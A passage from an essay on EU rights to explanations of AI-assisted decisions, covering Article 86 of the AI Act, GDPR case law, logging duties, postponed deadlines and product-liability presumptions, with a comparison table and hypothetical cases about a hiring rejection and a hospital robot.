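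The word "actually" seems to require a faithful explanation, not merely a plausible one. But the court did not ask for reasons in Baum and colleagues' sense. "You would have passed if you had earned €300 more a month" is a causal explanation that leaves out what the system took a low income to indicate. That omission may not matter to a customer who wants a phone contract.

The newer right, in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, covers decisions based on the output of most of the "high-risk" systems listed in an annex to the Act, which include systems for recruitment and credit scoring. The right belongs to anyone significantly affected by such a decision in a way that she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of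 the decision.

April could use this right even though Herbert made the final decision. The privacy law is less certain to help her, because it covers only fully automated decisions, and a human decision-maker of the kind Baum and colleagues recommend could take her case outside it. But a company can't avoid the law simply by having Herbert sign whatever the software produces. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

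The company could explain the software's role under Article 86 by saying that the software ranked April too low for the shortlist and that Herbert accepted the ranking. This is again a causal explanation. The "main elements of the decision" might include Herbert's own reasons, but the Act does not clearly require the company to find out the software's reasons.

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and their providers and users generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Like Winfield and Jirotka's ethical black box, a log may show which file a system opened and what it produced, but not why.

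These logging duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a 2026 regulation, part of the Omnibus package of amendments, postponed the main duties for recruitment software and other systems in the annex until 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, which would probably include a robot doctor, the date is 2 August 2028. It is less clear whether the postponement affects Article 86, which is in a separate chapter on remedies. April could argue that her right has applied since 2 August 2026. The company could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect.

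The table compares what the rules require.

| Rule | What someone has to show or explain | Reasons or causes? |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | That the product was unsafe and caused the damage | Causes, which a court may presume |
| Disclosure in product cases | The relevant evidence the defendant holds | Neither in particular |
| Logging under the AI Act | Events while the system was running | A partial record of causes |
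| Privacy law after *Dun & Bradstreet* | How the system actually used the person's data | Causes |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Causes for the system, and perhaps the human's reasons |

John's family would struggle to use either right to an explanation. The privacy law does not protect the data of people who have died, although national laws may. Article 86 gives the right to the person subject to the decision, and it may not cover a robot doctor regulated as a medical device. The family of a patient who dies could therefore have less right to an explanation than someone refused a phone contract.

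### Does it still pay to be inscrutable?

If victims had to prove exactly how a machine went wrong, a company could save money by selling one that nobody understood. The presumptions in the product liability directive are meant to prevent this. Suppose 100 families have claims against a manufacturer that all look likely, but a defect harmed only 60 of them. If the families had to prove exactly what went wrong, the manufacturer of a robot nobody understood might pay none of them. Under the presumptions, it might have to pay all 100, because it cannot show which 40 are mistaken. If engineers could examine the robot, the manufacturer would pay 60 under either rule. Selling a robot nobody understood could therefore save a company 60 payments without the presumptions, but add 40 with them.

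In real courts, some families will fail to show that a defect was likely, and some manufacturers will rebut the presumption with general evidence of safety. But the incentive is still in the right direction for deaths and injuries. It is much weaker for April, who has to rely on discrimination law, and for people who lose only money.

A manufacturer may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The maker of the ward robot could argue that nobody could have known what the robot had learned. This should fail if ordinary tests, such as moving the alarms to another corridor, would have revealed the problem, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, whether or not this manufacturer looked. It might succeed if the system was so complicated that no existing test would have worked, and the manufacturer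 would then benefit because the system was inscrutable. The directive lets governments remove the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to do without it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

A manufacturer can also gain from not knowing why its robot acted as it did. In the experiments with Taylor, people blamed developers more when an explanation revealed discrimination. A manufacturer that suspects its robot of something similar might prefer to accept the presumption, pay for a "defect" and never run the simulations that would show what the robot was trying to do. A court can order it to hand over and organize its records, but the disclosure rules do not obviously require it to run new simulations. The family could ask for access to the software and hire an expert to run them. But if the manufacturer has already offered full compensation, the family may have no claim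 left to pursue.
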